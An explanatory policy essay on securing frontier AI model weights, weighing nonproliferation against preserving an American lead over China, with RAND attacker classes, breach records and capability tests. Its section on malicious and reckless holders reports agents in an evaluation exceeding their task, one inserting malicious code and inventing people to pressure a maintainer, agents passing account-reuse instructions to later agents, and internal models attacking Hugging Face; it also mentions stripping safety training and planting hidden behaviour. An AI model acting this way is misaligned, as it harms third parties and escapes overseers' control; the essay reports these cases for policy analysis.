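# Why AI safety advocates and China hawks both want frontier model weights secured, and where their priorities differ

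## What model weights are, and who wants them protected

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and weight security means protecting them from theft, leaks and tampering. In the United States, AI safety advocates and China hawks both support weight security, though they disagree about much else in AI policy. Safety advocates, who worry most about catastrophe from misused or uncontrolled AI, want to keep dangerous capabilities away from reckless or malicious actors of any nationality. China hawks, who worry most that China might match or overtake the United States in AI, want to stop China from stealing American capabilities. Both groups care most about frontier models, which match or exceed the most capable models of their time.

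A language model turns text into numbers, passes them through many layers of arithmetic, and produces a probability for each possible next fragment of text. The plan of that arithmetic, called the architecture, is compact enough for an engineer to memorize. The model's skill lies in its weights, the numbers by which the arithmetic multiplies its inputs. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them little by little, over an enormous quantity of text, until the predictions improve. The trained weights are stored as a file. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research institute RAND, puts the file for a frontier model in the terabytes and cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Both models are long out of date, but frontier models are still very expensive to train, and the resulting weights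 still fit on a few hard drives.

Customers don't receive the weights file. When someone types into a chatbot, the text goes to the company's servers, where software runs the weights and sends back an answer. The company can filter the question, watch for suspicious patterns of use, close an account, or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model gives up those powers by publishing the file for anyone to download, run and modify.

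### What a thief gains and still lacks

A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model outside the developer's control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, lists content filters and user monitoring among the protections that developers apply during deployment. These are separate from the model, so the thief can run it without them. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, and that training is stored in the weights. But researchers have defeated it with fairly simple changes to the model, such as a short round of extra training on examples in which it complies. Nobody can then notice misuse, cut it off, or recall the copies.

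RAND says the thief then needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. A skilled thief may be able to work out the architecture from the structure of the weights. In 2024, RAND estimated that the computing power would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A few people with one harmful project can rent what they need, but a government that wants to use the model across its economy needs data centers full of chips, so the per-token figure understates its costs.

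Stolen weights are also not enough to show a thief how to make the next model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) compares the theft of weights with the theft of algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how for training a model. Weights give the thief "immediate, deployable capability", whereas insights carry over from one model to the next, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use them. The advantage from stolen weights also shrinks over time. According to figures cited in the paper, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. On that trend, a rival could match a stolen model two years later with an eighth of the computing power originally needed. The two kinds of theft overlap somewhat, since weights reveal some of the methods behind them, and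 a thief can train a new model on the stolen one's outputs.

How much it matters that stolen weights become outdated depends on who steals them. A group that wants help with a pathogen needs only one sufficiently capable model, which remains just as useful when a better one appears six months later. A state trying to catch up with American developers has to keep stealing newer models or learn to build its own.

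### RAND's attacker classes and security levels

Protecting model weights costs more against some attackers than others, so any policy has to start from a view of who might try to steal them. The common terms for describing attackers and defenses are still those RAND published in 2024. There are five classes of attacker, which RAND calls operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), and five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each defined by the class of attacker it should stop. The staff, time and money in each row are roughly the upper limit for that class.

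| Attacker class | Staff and time | Budget for the operation | Starting position | Level that should stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited professional expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | SL1 |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own attack tools, no access | SL2 |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with far less money and skill | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; the insider has access instead | SL3 |
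| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from varied professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover | SL4 |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access that a state has developed over decades | SL5 |

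The rows describe operations, so one attacker can appear in several of them. The top cyber-capable nations can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers the few they want most. A policymaker who names China as the adversary therefore still has to choose a level, and that choice also depends on how badly China wants the weights.

To decide which defenses belong at each level, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways of getting at weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and military seizure. The experts judged how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker, and RAND placed the matching defense at the lowest level where the attack became a realistic threat. Each level includes the defenses of the levels below it. SL1 is ordinary good practice, such as multifactor authentication. SL2 keeps the weights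 only on servers, not laptops, but does not cover insiders, whom RAND counts among the biggest remaining risks at that level. SL3 addresses insiders by limiting access to a few people, who work with the weights through software that makes copying hard. SL4 adds isolated storage and hardware that caps how fast data can leave. Because weight files are large, the cap gives a security team time to notice a theft. At one megabyte a second, a single terabyte takes more than eleven days to get out.

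RAND defines SL5 more cautiously than the four levels below it. It describes a system at SL1 to SL4 as one that "can likely thwart" the relevant attackers, and a system at SL5 as one that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of them. The evidence is also thinner at the top, because the experts largely agreed about what the three weaker classes of attacker could do but disagreed much more about the two strongest. RAND offers its lists of measures as a starting point for security teams and says they are not a compliance regime, so a company that announces it has reached SL3 is reporting its own or an outsider's judgment.

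The scale has nevertheless remained in use. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted it in 2026 with the attackers' budgets unchanged and extended it to cover know-how. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* uses SL5 as the design target for guarded buildings that would run trained models.

### The record of leaks and thefts

In the best-known losses of model weights, someone leaked a copy that the developer had shared, so better security at the developer's own offices would not have prevented them. In early 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the files on a public forum. In January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a version of a Mistral model. RAND cites both episodes and counts "at least one known case (and arguably two)" in which the weights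 of a model among the most capable of its time were permanently leaked.

Intruders recently broke into Fireworks AI and reached model weights. The company runs and trains models for more than 10,000 customers.

Fireworks discovered on October 6, 2026 that someone was using its internal credentials. Its first notice reported no sign that the intruder had reached customers' models or datasets. On October 23, criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted some of its research machines, and a day later they used that access to get into Fireworks' development systems. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that the company's updated notice of November 9 attributed the first intrusion to a well-known, financially motivated group and added datasets and "other AI-related data" to the losses. Two Chinese-language accounts of the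 same notice are more specific. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) lists unfinished model weights belonging to a small number of customers among the data accessed, and *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026) calls the weights incomplete.

Outsiders have broken in and reached unpublished weights, and the victim has publicly confirmed it. None of these accounts identifies a frontier model among those weights, and the criminals seem to have had a different aim, since 杨 describes a scheme to steal access to AI services and resell it. By early December 2026, no frontier developer had publicly confirmed the theft of its own leading model's weights.

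The absence of any known state theft of frontier weights offers little reassurance. Fireworks went from reporting no loss of customers' models to reporting some within about a month, and its intruders were ordinary criminals. States are much harder to catch. According to RAND, most advanced intruders stay inside a network for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public. The public record would therefore look roughly the same whether no state had stolen frontier weights or one had done so competently.

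### Two camps and one measure

Safety advocates tend to start from what a model can do. A representative example is the Responsible Scaling Policy of Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Version 2.2, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarizes, sorts models into AI Safety Levels. If a model could meaningfully help novices create and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, Anthropic commits to stronger security and tighter controls on its use. This commitment depends on how dangerous the model is, so it would apply even if China had no AI industry. It serves the nonproliferation goal of securing weights to keep dangerous capabilities from reckless or malicious actors of any nationality.

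China hawks pursue the national-lead goal, which is to secure weights so that China does not gain American AI capabilities by theft. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for this in a chapter on securing the laboratories in his long essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wrote that American companies guarded their work so loosely that they were in effect handing it to the Chinese Communist Party, and that a lead built with vast amounts of money and computing power would be worth little if Beijing could copy the result. On this view, theft by China would be a disaster even if China then used the model with perfect care, because the United States would lose its lead.

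Hardly anyone holds only one of the two goals. Aschenbrenner had worked on the safety of superhuman AI at OpenAI and valued an American lead partly because it would leave time to get safety right. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued for keeping advanced chips from China. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, appeals to both goals in arguing for special hardware to protect weights. It warns that an adversary who stole them could "erase potentially years of technological advantage and exacerbate race dynamics", and could also strip out the safeguards and spread an unconstrained version of the model. It is therefore safer to treat the camps as two goals that people hold in different proportions than as two separate groups of people.

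The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this kind of cooperation an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on an outcome while disagreeing, or staying silent, about the principle behind it. In one of his examples, a law protecting endangered species can win votes from people who believe they have duties to nature, people who worry about the stability of ecosystems, and people who want the medicines that rare plants might yield. Sunstein considered such agreements practical because judges and legislators would seldom act if they had to agree on first principles beforehand.

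People with different reasons for supporting a measure can agree on it while it stays general, but their agreement comes under strain when someone has to fill in the details, because the details depend on the reason. For example, those who want a rare plant protected for its medicines may lose interest once a laboratory can synthesize the compound. "Secure the weights" is at present a general measure of this sort, and a policymaker who has to turn it into rules or a budget will soon have to be specific.

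They must decide what the policy is for and which attackers it should stop, since a criminal gang, a disgruntled engineer and a foreign intelligence service call for different defenses. They must also decide whether to protect know-how as well as weights, how strong the protection has to be, and by what date. If weights are worth guarding at great expense, that raises the question of which American models their developers should still be free to publish. The policy also has to consider chips, because a thief needs them to run a stolen model, and the government's role, because no company has much experience defending against an attacker with a thousand people and a billion dollars. Beijing's reaction matters too, since Chinese leaders may read tighter American security as ordinary prudence or as preparation to win a race, and may adjust their own precautions accordingly.

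## Securing weights to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading

The nonproliferation case for weight security rests on five claims. Some models can help people do catastrophic harm. Their developers limit that help through refusals, monitoring and account bans. Theft removes those restrictions. Nobody can recall the stolen copies. Each new holder adds some chance that someone will cause a catastrophe with the model, deliberately or carelessly. The evidence is good for the middle claims but patchier for the first and last.

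### What the models can do

The capability is easiest to show for cyberattacks. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the longest hacking task that a model can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 its estimate was every 4.7 months. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, two later models beat the faster trend. One of them, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. The networks were small, nobody was defending them, and the model started with access to them, so the results don't show how it would perform against a well-run bank.

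Biology is harder to judge. SecureBio, an organization that tests models for biological misuse, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on difficult virology questions. The model scored about 61 percent, against an expert baseline of 21.6 percent, according to the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). But making a virus takes much more than answering questions about viruses.

The best evidence on that difference comes from a trial with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave half of them internet access and the other half internet access plus the leading models of mid-2025, with the safety filters off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with models finished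 the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without, though the group with models tended to get further through the steps. Across all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts and found that the models had often given bad advice, which helped explain the result. Many people had taken the result as proof that laboratory skill comes only with practice, but one step, choosing the right DNA fragments from a list, was pure desk work. The original analysis credited 56 people in the model group with requesting the right fragments. In their last attempts at the bench, only 29 used a combination and a method that could have worked,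 and 12 of those succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. So the trial offers little reassurance about current models, though only a new trial could show how much they help. For now, a policymaker can treat the cyber capability as established and the biological one as likely enough to plan for.

### What theft removes

Developers catch some misuse of the models they host. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic found misuse by spyware vendors, state-sponsored propagandists and others between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, its systems blocked a request for help with a grant application for research to make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity better. If the applicant had used a stolen copy of the model, Anthropic could not have seen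 or blocked the request.

SecureBio's tests roughly simulate the theft of a model's weights, because OpenAI supplied the same underlying model with different safeguards. One benchmark consists of requests for help evading the checks that DNA-synthesis companies run on their orders. The model refused every request when it had the safeguards that customers face. A variant without biological safeguards refused none and scored about 70 percent. A thief would start with a copy that has refusal training but no filters. In an early version of the model, switching off only the filters cut refusals to 2 percent. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an update that refused every request even with the filters off.

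That update would slow a thief down, but probably not for long. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a large open-weight model with less than $200 of computing power. A developer might instead try to delete the dangerous capability. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (Proud and Fram, 2026) tested existing methods on harmless stand-ins, and none durably removed a skill without damaging related ones. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data looks more promising. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that this resists later tampering about ten times better than defenses added after training, though it may weaken some useful skills. Until a developer has done that successfully, almost every other safeguard depends on the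 weights not being stolen.

Catching someone who stole model weights would not undo the theft, because the thief could not prove that every copy had been erased. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain advanced AI, calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. If the weights leak online, websites can take them down, which stops casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded them keeps a working copy.

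### Malicious and reckless holders

Some holders of the weights would be malicious: criminals, terrorists or hostile states that want to do harm or accept it in pursuit of another goal. Others would be reckless, such as a developer or government that doesn't want a catastrophe but would run the model, or build on it, with fewer precautions than its makers took.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) shows how careless use can occur even at an organization that is trying to be careful. It describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July, for which AISI had given AI agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In ten of the runs, an agent went beyond its task and acted against real people and organizations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into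 accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. Some of the agents had received faulty instructions that made the exercise look impossible by legitimate means, which may have encouraged them.

AISI noticed strange network traffic, contained the incident within about an hour and paused its riskiest tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports tighter controls on internet access and live monitoring of the agents. A reckless holder of a stolen model would also run it without filters, perhaps with nobody watching the traffic. Leading developers have accidents too. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how OpenAI's own models attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face that same month. The original developer could therefore also cause a disaster, even if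 the weights are never stolen.

Weight security helps keep dangerous models from both terrorists and reckless companies or governments, but the defenses that back it up differ. Terrorists won't follow safety advice, so stopping them takes police work, screening of DNA orders, and software with fewer vulnerabilities. A reckless company or government has its own reasons to avoid a disaster, so testing standards, shared safety methods, liability and treaties can influence it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) summarizes a plan with a similar division, called *Superintelligence Strategy*, in which states threaten to sabotage each other's most destabilizing AI projects, while weight security and export controls keep the technology from rogue actors. Threatening sabotage makes more sense against a state, which has data centers to target,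 than against a small group renting computers under a false name, which has very little to lose.

Real people can be hard to sort into the two groups. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) identifies some of the users Anthropic blocked as scientists, and a scientist who proposes making a virus more dangerous may sincerely believe the work will help with vaccines. A government can belong to both groups at once if it uses a stolen model to attack its enemies and rushes to train a more powerful successor.

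### How risk grows with the number of holders

Suppose each holder of a dangerous model has a 2 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe with it. With ten holders, the chance that all of them get through the year safely is 0.98^10, or about 82 percent, so the yearly risk rises from 2 percent to about 18 percent. The risk also builds up over time because nobody can take the copies back. Over five years, it comes to about 10 percent with one holder and 64 percent with ten.

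Nobody has measured the 2 percent. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, includes the judgment that the spread of such models is a low-probability, high-impact risk. That is compatible with 2 percent, but also with 0.2 percent. The figure should also count only the danger the weights add. A state that already runs an advanced weapons program may gain little from a model that would greatly expand what a small group could do.

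The sum also assumes that the holders' chances are independent, which is unlikely if they hold copies of the same model. In AISI's exercise, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, while all the other models together did so in one of 79. Every copy would share a tendency like that. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

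If half of each holder's 2 percent risk came from a flaw in the model that would strike all ten holders together, and the other half from the holder's own conduct, the yearly risk of at least one catastrophe would fall from 18 percent to about 10 percent. If all of it came from the shared flaw, the yearly risk would be 2 percent, the same as with one holder. The average number of catastrophes would hardly change, at about one every five years, but they would come in clusters. Malicious use can also cluster, since one successful attack may teach others how to do it.

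Holders are also unlikely to be equally dangerous. Suppose one has an 11 percent chance and the other nine have 1 percent each, so the average is still 2 percent. The total risk is then about 19 percent. Keeping the weights from the most dangerous holder would cut it to 9 percent, while keeping them from one of the others would cut it only to 18 percent. But a developer can't choose who receives a stolen model, because the thief may sell it or put it online, and ten holders can then become thousands. Preventing the first theft is therefore worth far more than preventing a later one.

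### Why the least secure developer matters most

For the goal of nonproliferation, a copy of the weights held by an American criminal gang matters as much as one held by an equally dangerous gang abroad. Nationality matters only as evidence of what a holder is likely to do, though some foreign intelligence services would be among the most dangerous holders. A nonproliferation policy therefore has to cover American employees and customers as well as foreign spies. Good security at a Chinese developer with a dangerous unpublished model also serves this goal.

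A thief who wants a dangerous capability can steal it from whichever developer with that capability has the weakest security. If five companies have such models, and four have a 1 percent yearly chance of losing the weights while the fifth has a 20 percent chance, the chance that at least one model is stolen in a given year is about 23 percent. Halving the risk at all four of the more secure companies would probably be very expensive and would lower the total to about 22 percent, while halving it at the fifth would lower the total to about 14 percent.

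Bengio and colleagues note that some companies have committed to protecting their weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitment. The extreme case is a developer that deliberately publishes a dangerous model, since no amount of security at other companies can make up for it.

The argument applies less to a state that is trying to catch up, which still has to break into the leading company.

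### Objections

Many critics say that security only delays the spread of a capability, and the delay can be short. AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Agents may also be able to reconstruct what a developer withholds. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) introduces a test of whether agents can recreate specialized biology software from limited public information. SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards scored between 78 and 107 percent across the test's tasks and in some cases beat the published tools.

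Securing one company's weights can keep people from getting that model, but it can't permanently keep them from getting the capability. Delay still reduces risk. In the example above, the risk is 2 percent in a year with one holder, compared with 18 percent with ten. If defenders use that year to halve harm-doers' chances of success, ten holders would then pose a risk of just under 10 percent. Without such preparations, securing weights mostly postpones the danger. AISI wrote in May of a "critical window to build resilience" against AI-assisted hacking. The British Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced up to £300 million in public money and company commitments for defenses against biological threats.

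Others object that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers. These capabilities do help defenders. AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to look for weaknesses in a test version of its research platform, and found and fixed several. But defenders can use a model without holding its weights. Barnett and colleagues list "structured access", in which the developer gives a limited set of users controlled access to the model, alongside weight security as a way to limit proliferation. This answers most of the objection, though a hospital or a ministry may be unable to send its data to another company's servers, and a cautious developer may turn away people it should help. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that one Anthropic model answered only about 37 percent of benign biology questions before the figure jumped to 57 percent in early November.

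The most awkward objection is that a developer's own safeguards may fail, so that a criminal doesn't need to steal the weights. One project collected more than 60,000 successful attempts to make leading models break their developers' rules, and Bengio and colleagues describe the success rate of such attacks as falling but still relatively high. However, a developer can fix a failure on its own servers for every user at once, which it can't do with a stolen copy. Still, the easier it is to misuse a model through an ordinary account, the less a thief gains by taking the weights, so spending on weight security does the most good where the safeguards for customers already work.

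### How the policy goes wrong

The most likely mistake is strong protection at the leading companies and almost none at the firms just behind them. A rule can cause this unintentionally if it covers only frontier models, because a company drops out of it when its rivals pull ahead, even though its model is just as dangerous as before. A rule based on what a model can do would keep that company covered.

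A regulator can look for this failure before anyone steals anything. It would list every developer whose model has crossed a given danger line, when the model crossed it, and when adequate protection was in place. Long gaps between the two dates, or a missing second date, would show that the policy has left some dangerous models without adequate protection. The regulator would need a common test for when a model crosses the line, because developers currently set their own, different danger lines.

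A policy aimed at foreign spies can also fail if it screens overseas visitors but leaves hundreds of employees and contractors able to copy the weights. An inventory of every copy and everyone with access would reveal this gap, and so would a leak by an authorized employee or contractor. Even if the weights stay secure, the policy fails if defenders don't use the delay. That would be clear if open-weight models reached a capability that companies had guarded for six months, and hospitals and water utilities still hadn't fixed the weaknesses the guarded models had found.

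## Securing weights to preserve an American lead over China

If the goal is to preserve an American lead, the value of securing a model's weights depends on what China already has. Once a Chinese developer has trained an equally capable model, China would gain very little by stealing the American one.

### What a lead consists of

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from a company that would profit from some of its recommendations, divides the competition into four parts: who builds the most capable models, who adopts AI fastest at home, whose AI the rest of the world uses, and who stays politically stable while the economy changes. Computing power matters for all four, and the United States has a large advantage in it. An article in Just Security cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis that gave the United States about 74 percent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity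 and China 14 percent. The American lead in models is much smaller. Anthropic puts it at several months or more, and Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, put it at six to nine months. Adoption is harder to measure, because Chinese developers publish good models that anyone can run cheaply.

A thief who steals a model's weights gets its capability without the developer's chips or customers. The argument for spending heavily to prevent this rests on the belief that a short lead in AI capability could decide much larger military and economic contests. Leopold Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to make this case in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. Iraq's army was as large as the American-led coalition's or larger, but the coalition's weapons were 20 to 30 years more advanced.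 The coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to do a century's worth of military research in under a decade. A country one to three years ahead in AI could then be decades ahead in weapons. He also thinks automated labor could raise economic growth to tens of percent a year.

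The war is good evidence of what decades of progress in weapons can do. The claim that AI could produce that much progress in a few years is a forecast, and new weapons would still need factories and testing. In a more current example, Anthropic says that if a Chinese company had been first to build a model as good as Claude Mythos Preview, the Chinese government could have used it to find and exploit software flaws before American defenders had anything comparable.

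Stealing weights is also cheap compared with developing a frontier model. An operation rated OC4 on RAND's scale costs at most about a twentieth of what Google reportedly spent on training Gemini Ultra. Even an OC5 operation could be cheap for a state hoping to match an entire foreign industry.

### From research secrets to unreleased models

In *Lock Down the Labs*, his June 2024 chapter on security, Aschenbrenner worried that China would steal the weights of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can. He conceded that stealing GPT-4 would have done little for China. But he thought AGI might arrive in 2027, and he wanted work on security to start years in advance because protecting weights from a state means redesigning hardware and data centers. He thought algorithmic insights needed protection immediately. He estimated that they could soon be worth as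 much as a tenfold or even hundredfold increase in computing power, and predicted that American companies would leak the crucial ones to China within 12 to 24 months.

Less than a year later, *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* shifted attention to models that companies use or test internally. In it, Christopher Covino and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, start from a narrow American lead, then estimated at seven to ten months, and the observation that the best models exist inside companies before the public sees them. Some of these models are future products, and others are specialized tools for AI research.

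The case for guarding unreleased models first is strong. A Chinese company gains less from stealing the weights of a released model, because it can open accounts with the American developer and train its own model on the answers it gets. It can't do that with an unreleased model. Covino and Delaney also describe how a thief could distill a large stolen model into smaller ones that need fewer chips. An intruder who can copy an unfinished model may also be able to tamper with it, for instance by planting behavior that no test detects and that appears only later.

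In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anyone who stole the weights would have had the same help finding flaws, while most defenders had no access to the model.

### Stolen automated researchers

A stolen model that can do AI research helps the thief build its successor, so the benefit can last much longer than with other stolen models. In the scenario that worries Aschenbrenner most, China steals such a model just as its American developer is about to use it to automate research. China could then automate its own research, even if it had been far behind. In *AI 2027*, a fictional account of the coming years, China steals Agent-2, a model that speeds up research at the leading American company.

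In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee reaches a similar conclusion by considering what a thief would do with the weights. Banerjee doubts that a state could make money by selling access to a stolen model, because the original developer has more chips and could undercut it. But an unreleased model that made research five times faster would help a lagging country jump ahead. If the developer had also trained it on internal documents, the thief could ask it about the developer's research methods.

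Suppose a Chinese developer is a year behind an American one, and the American developer starts using an internal model that triples its pace of research. Over the next twelve months, the American company does three years' work at the old pace and the Chinese company does one, so the gap grows from one year's work to three. If the Chinese company steals the model at the start and triples its pace too, the gap stays at one year. However, AI research needs not only ideas but also chips to run experiments. If a chip shortage means the stolen model makes Chinese research only 50 percent faster, the gap still grows to two and a half years, half a year less than without the theft.

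Using such a model effectively also takes practice. In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies how technologies spread, cites an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up bad AI output, and they had to reorganize their jobs around directing and monitoring agents. A thief with only the weights would have to learn much of this independently, although the stolen model could help.

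### How much security, and who pays

All four main texts conclude that companies cannot keep out a determined state by themselves. Covino and Delaney ask the least of the government. They want it to find out what internal models can do, warn companies about attackers, publish voluntary guidance, and put one agency in charge of helping the industry. They worry partly that Chinese hackers could know more about the best American models than American leaders do.

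In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold (2025) argues for binding rules. He says secure data centers take years to build while models improve in months, and that catching spies after a theft is too late when the loss could give Beijing a lasting monopoly on power. He would leave low-risk models almost alone, require safety tests and some secrecy for the middle tier, and treat the riskiest models as state secrets, with audited data centers and security clearances for staff. His tiers reflect how dangerous a model is, based on features such as autonomy and strategic planning, so they would serve the nonproliferation goal too. A regulator concerned only with preserving the American lead would also have to consider whether China already has the same capabilities.

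In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who worked on RAND's 2024 report, observes that a company bears only a fraction of the harm if an adversary compromises its systems, and that it falls behind its American competitors if it alone spends heavily on security. No existing facility can both make full use of frontier models and protect them from the most capable states. Nevo proposes a two- to three-year program, led by the White House, to develop secure hardware and software, vet staff, and have intelligence agencies attack the defenses every quarter. The government would first build small secure sites that can run models but not train them, and then full-size data centers costing tens of billions of dollars.

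Nevo aims for "optionality", which means having SL5 protection ready without yet deciding whether to use it. This is a sensible way to handle disagreement about when AGI will come, because preparing too late could mean years without adequate protection, while doing it too early wastes some money. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights, a leader of the SL5 Task Force describes about 40 people from different companies and organizations who want American developers to have the option of SL5 protection within three years.

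Aschenbrenner asks for the strictest security, with data centers cut off from the internet and guarded like military bases, researchers working in secure rooms, and limits on their freedom to leave. He thinks only something close to a government project could reduce the chance of a successful Chinese theft to below 10 percent. So far Washington has not reacted as he expected. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds Aschenbrenner's forecasts better on computing and energy than on politics, and contrasts the crackdown Aschenbrenner foresaw with commercial deals and looser chip controls.

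Such measures would slow research. Aschenbrenner replies that America is better off moving at 90 percent of its speed with its secrets intact than at full speed with everything stolen. That is true if China would otherwise steal nearly everything. But if China is six months behind, keeps up with the current American pace, and steals nothing, a 10 percent slowdown would shrink the American lead by 1.2 months each year and eliminate it in five years. Someone who wants to protect the lead should therefore begin with measures that barely slow research, such as Nevo's preparations, and accept larger delays only for models whose theft would do more damage.

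### Whether one stolen model matters without the chips

In early 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected China to steal the first models able to replace human experts. In *DeepSeek’s success isn’t much of an update on a smaller US-China gap*, he concludes that the two countries would then have similar models and differ mainly in computing power, how quickly China could adapt the stolen model, and how well each country used it. He thought computing power would matter most.

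RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that China can gather enough chips for a few important projects to train its own models, but that its limited total capacity restricts how widely it can deploy them. For a stolen model, the shares in the Federal Reserve analysis imply that, all else equal, the United States could run about five copies for every one that China ran. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping Up with the GPTs*, copying other companies' ideas probably can't make up for a tenfold difference in computing power.

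Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that China could outbuild the United States, because electricity would become a bigger constraint than chips and China builds power plants faster. That argument looks weaker now. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

Some uses of a stolen model need only a few copies. An intelligence agency looking for flaws in American networks or a weapons laboratory doesn't have to serve hundreds of millions of users. One stolen model is therefore unlikely to change the economic balance, but it could make a real difference to espionage and cyberwarfare. It would matter most if it could also speed up research with the chips China has.

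Greenblatt also expected the United States to steal Chinese models if China were ahead. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has since advised American policymakers to prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI technology if China develops it first. Someone who cares only about the American lead can consistently support both securing American models and stealing Chinese ones. But such a theft would conflict with the goal of nonproliferation, because one more party would hold a dangerous model.

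### The best model or the widest use

Ding's book on earlier technologies, which Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025) summarizes, argues that leadership depends less on inventing a technology than on spreading it through the economy. He therefore rejects the idea that the country with the best model wins. Electricity took decades to transform armies, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. Ding doubts that China would be good at spreading AI, since its businesses use cloud computing at about half the American rate. CNAS, too, argues that a country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and military strength, and might fail.

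Some hawks also put adoption first. *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, a strategy paper from the consultancy American Global Strategies, defines success as getting governments and companies around the world to choose American AI, which depends on price and quantity as well as performance. China is a serious competitor on those terms and can win customers from the United States without stealing American models. By March 2026, developers had built more than 100,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen family, according to *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the USCC, the congressional commission on China.

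Anthropic agrees that having the best model isn't enough, but thinks the best model brings most of the other advantages, because customers want capable models. It also expects armies to field new AI capabilities within weeks. Ding replies that this timetable comes from the war in Ukraine, where he thinks people have exaggerated the role of AI in drones. One of his readers objected that Ding hardly considers what would happen if AI began to improve itself quickly.

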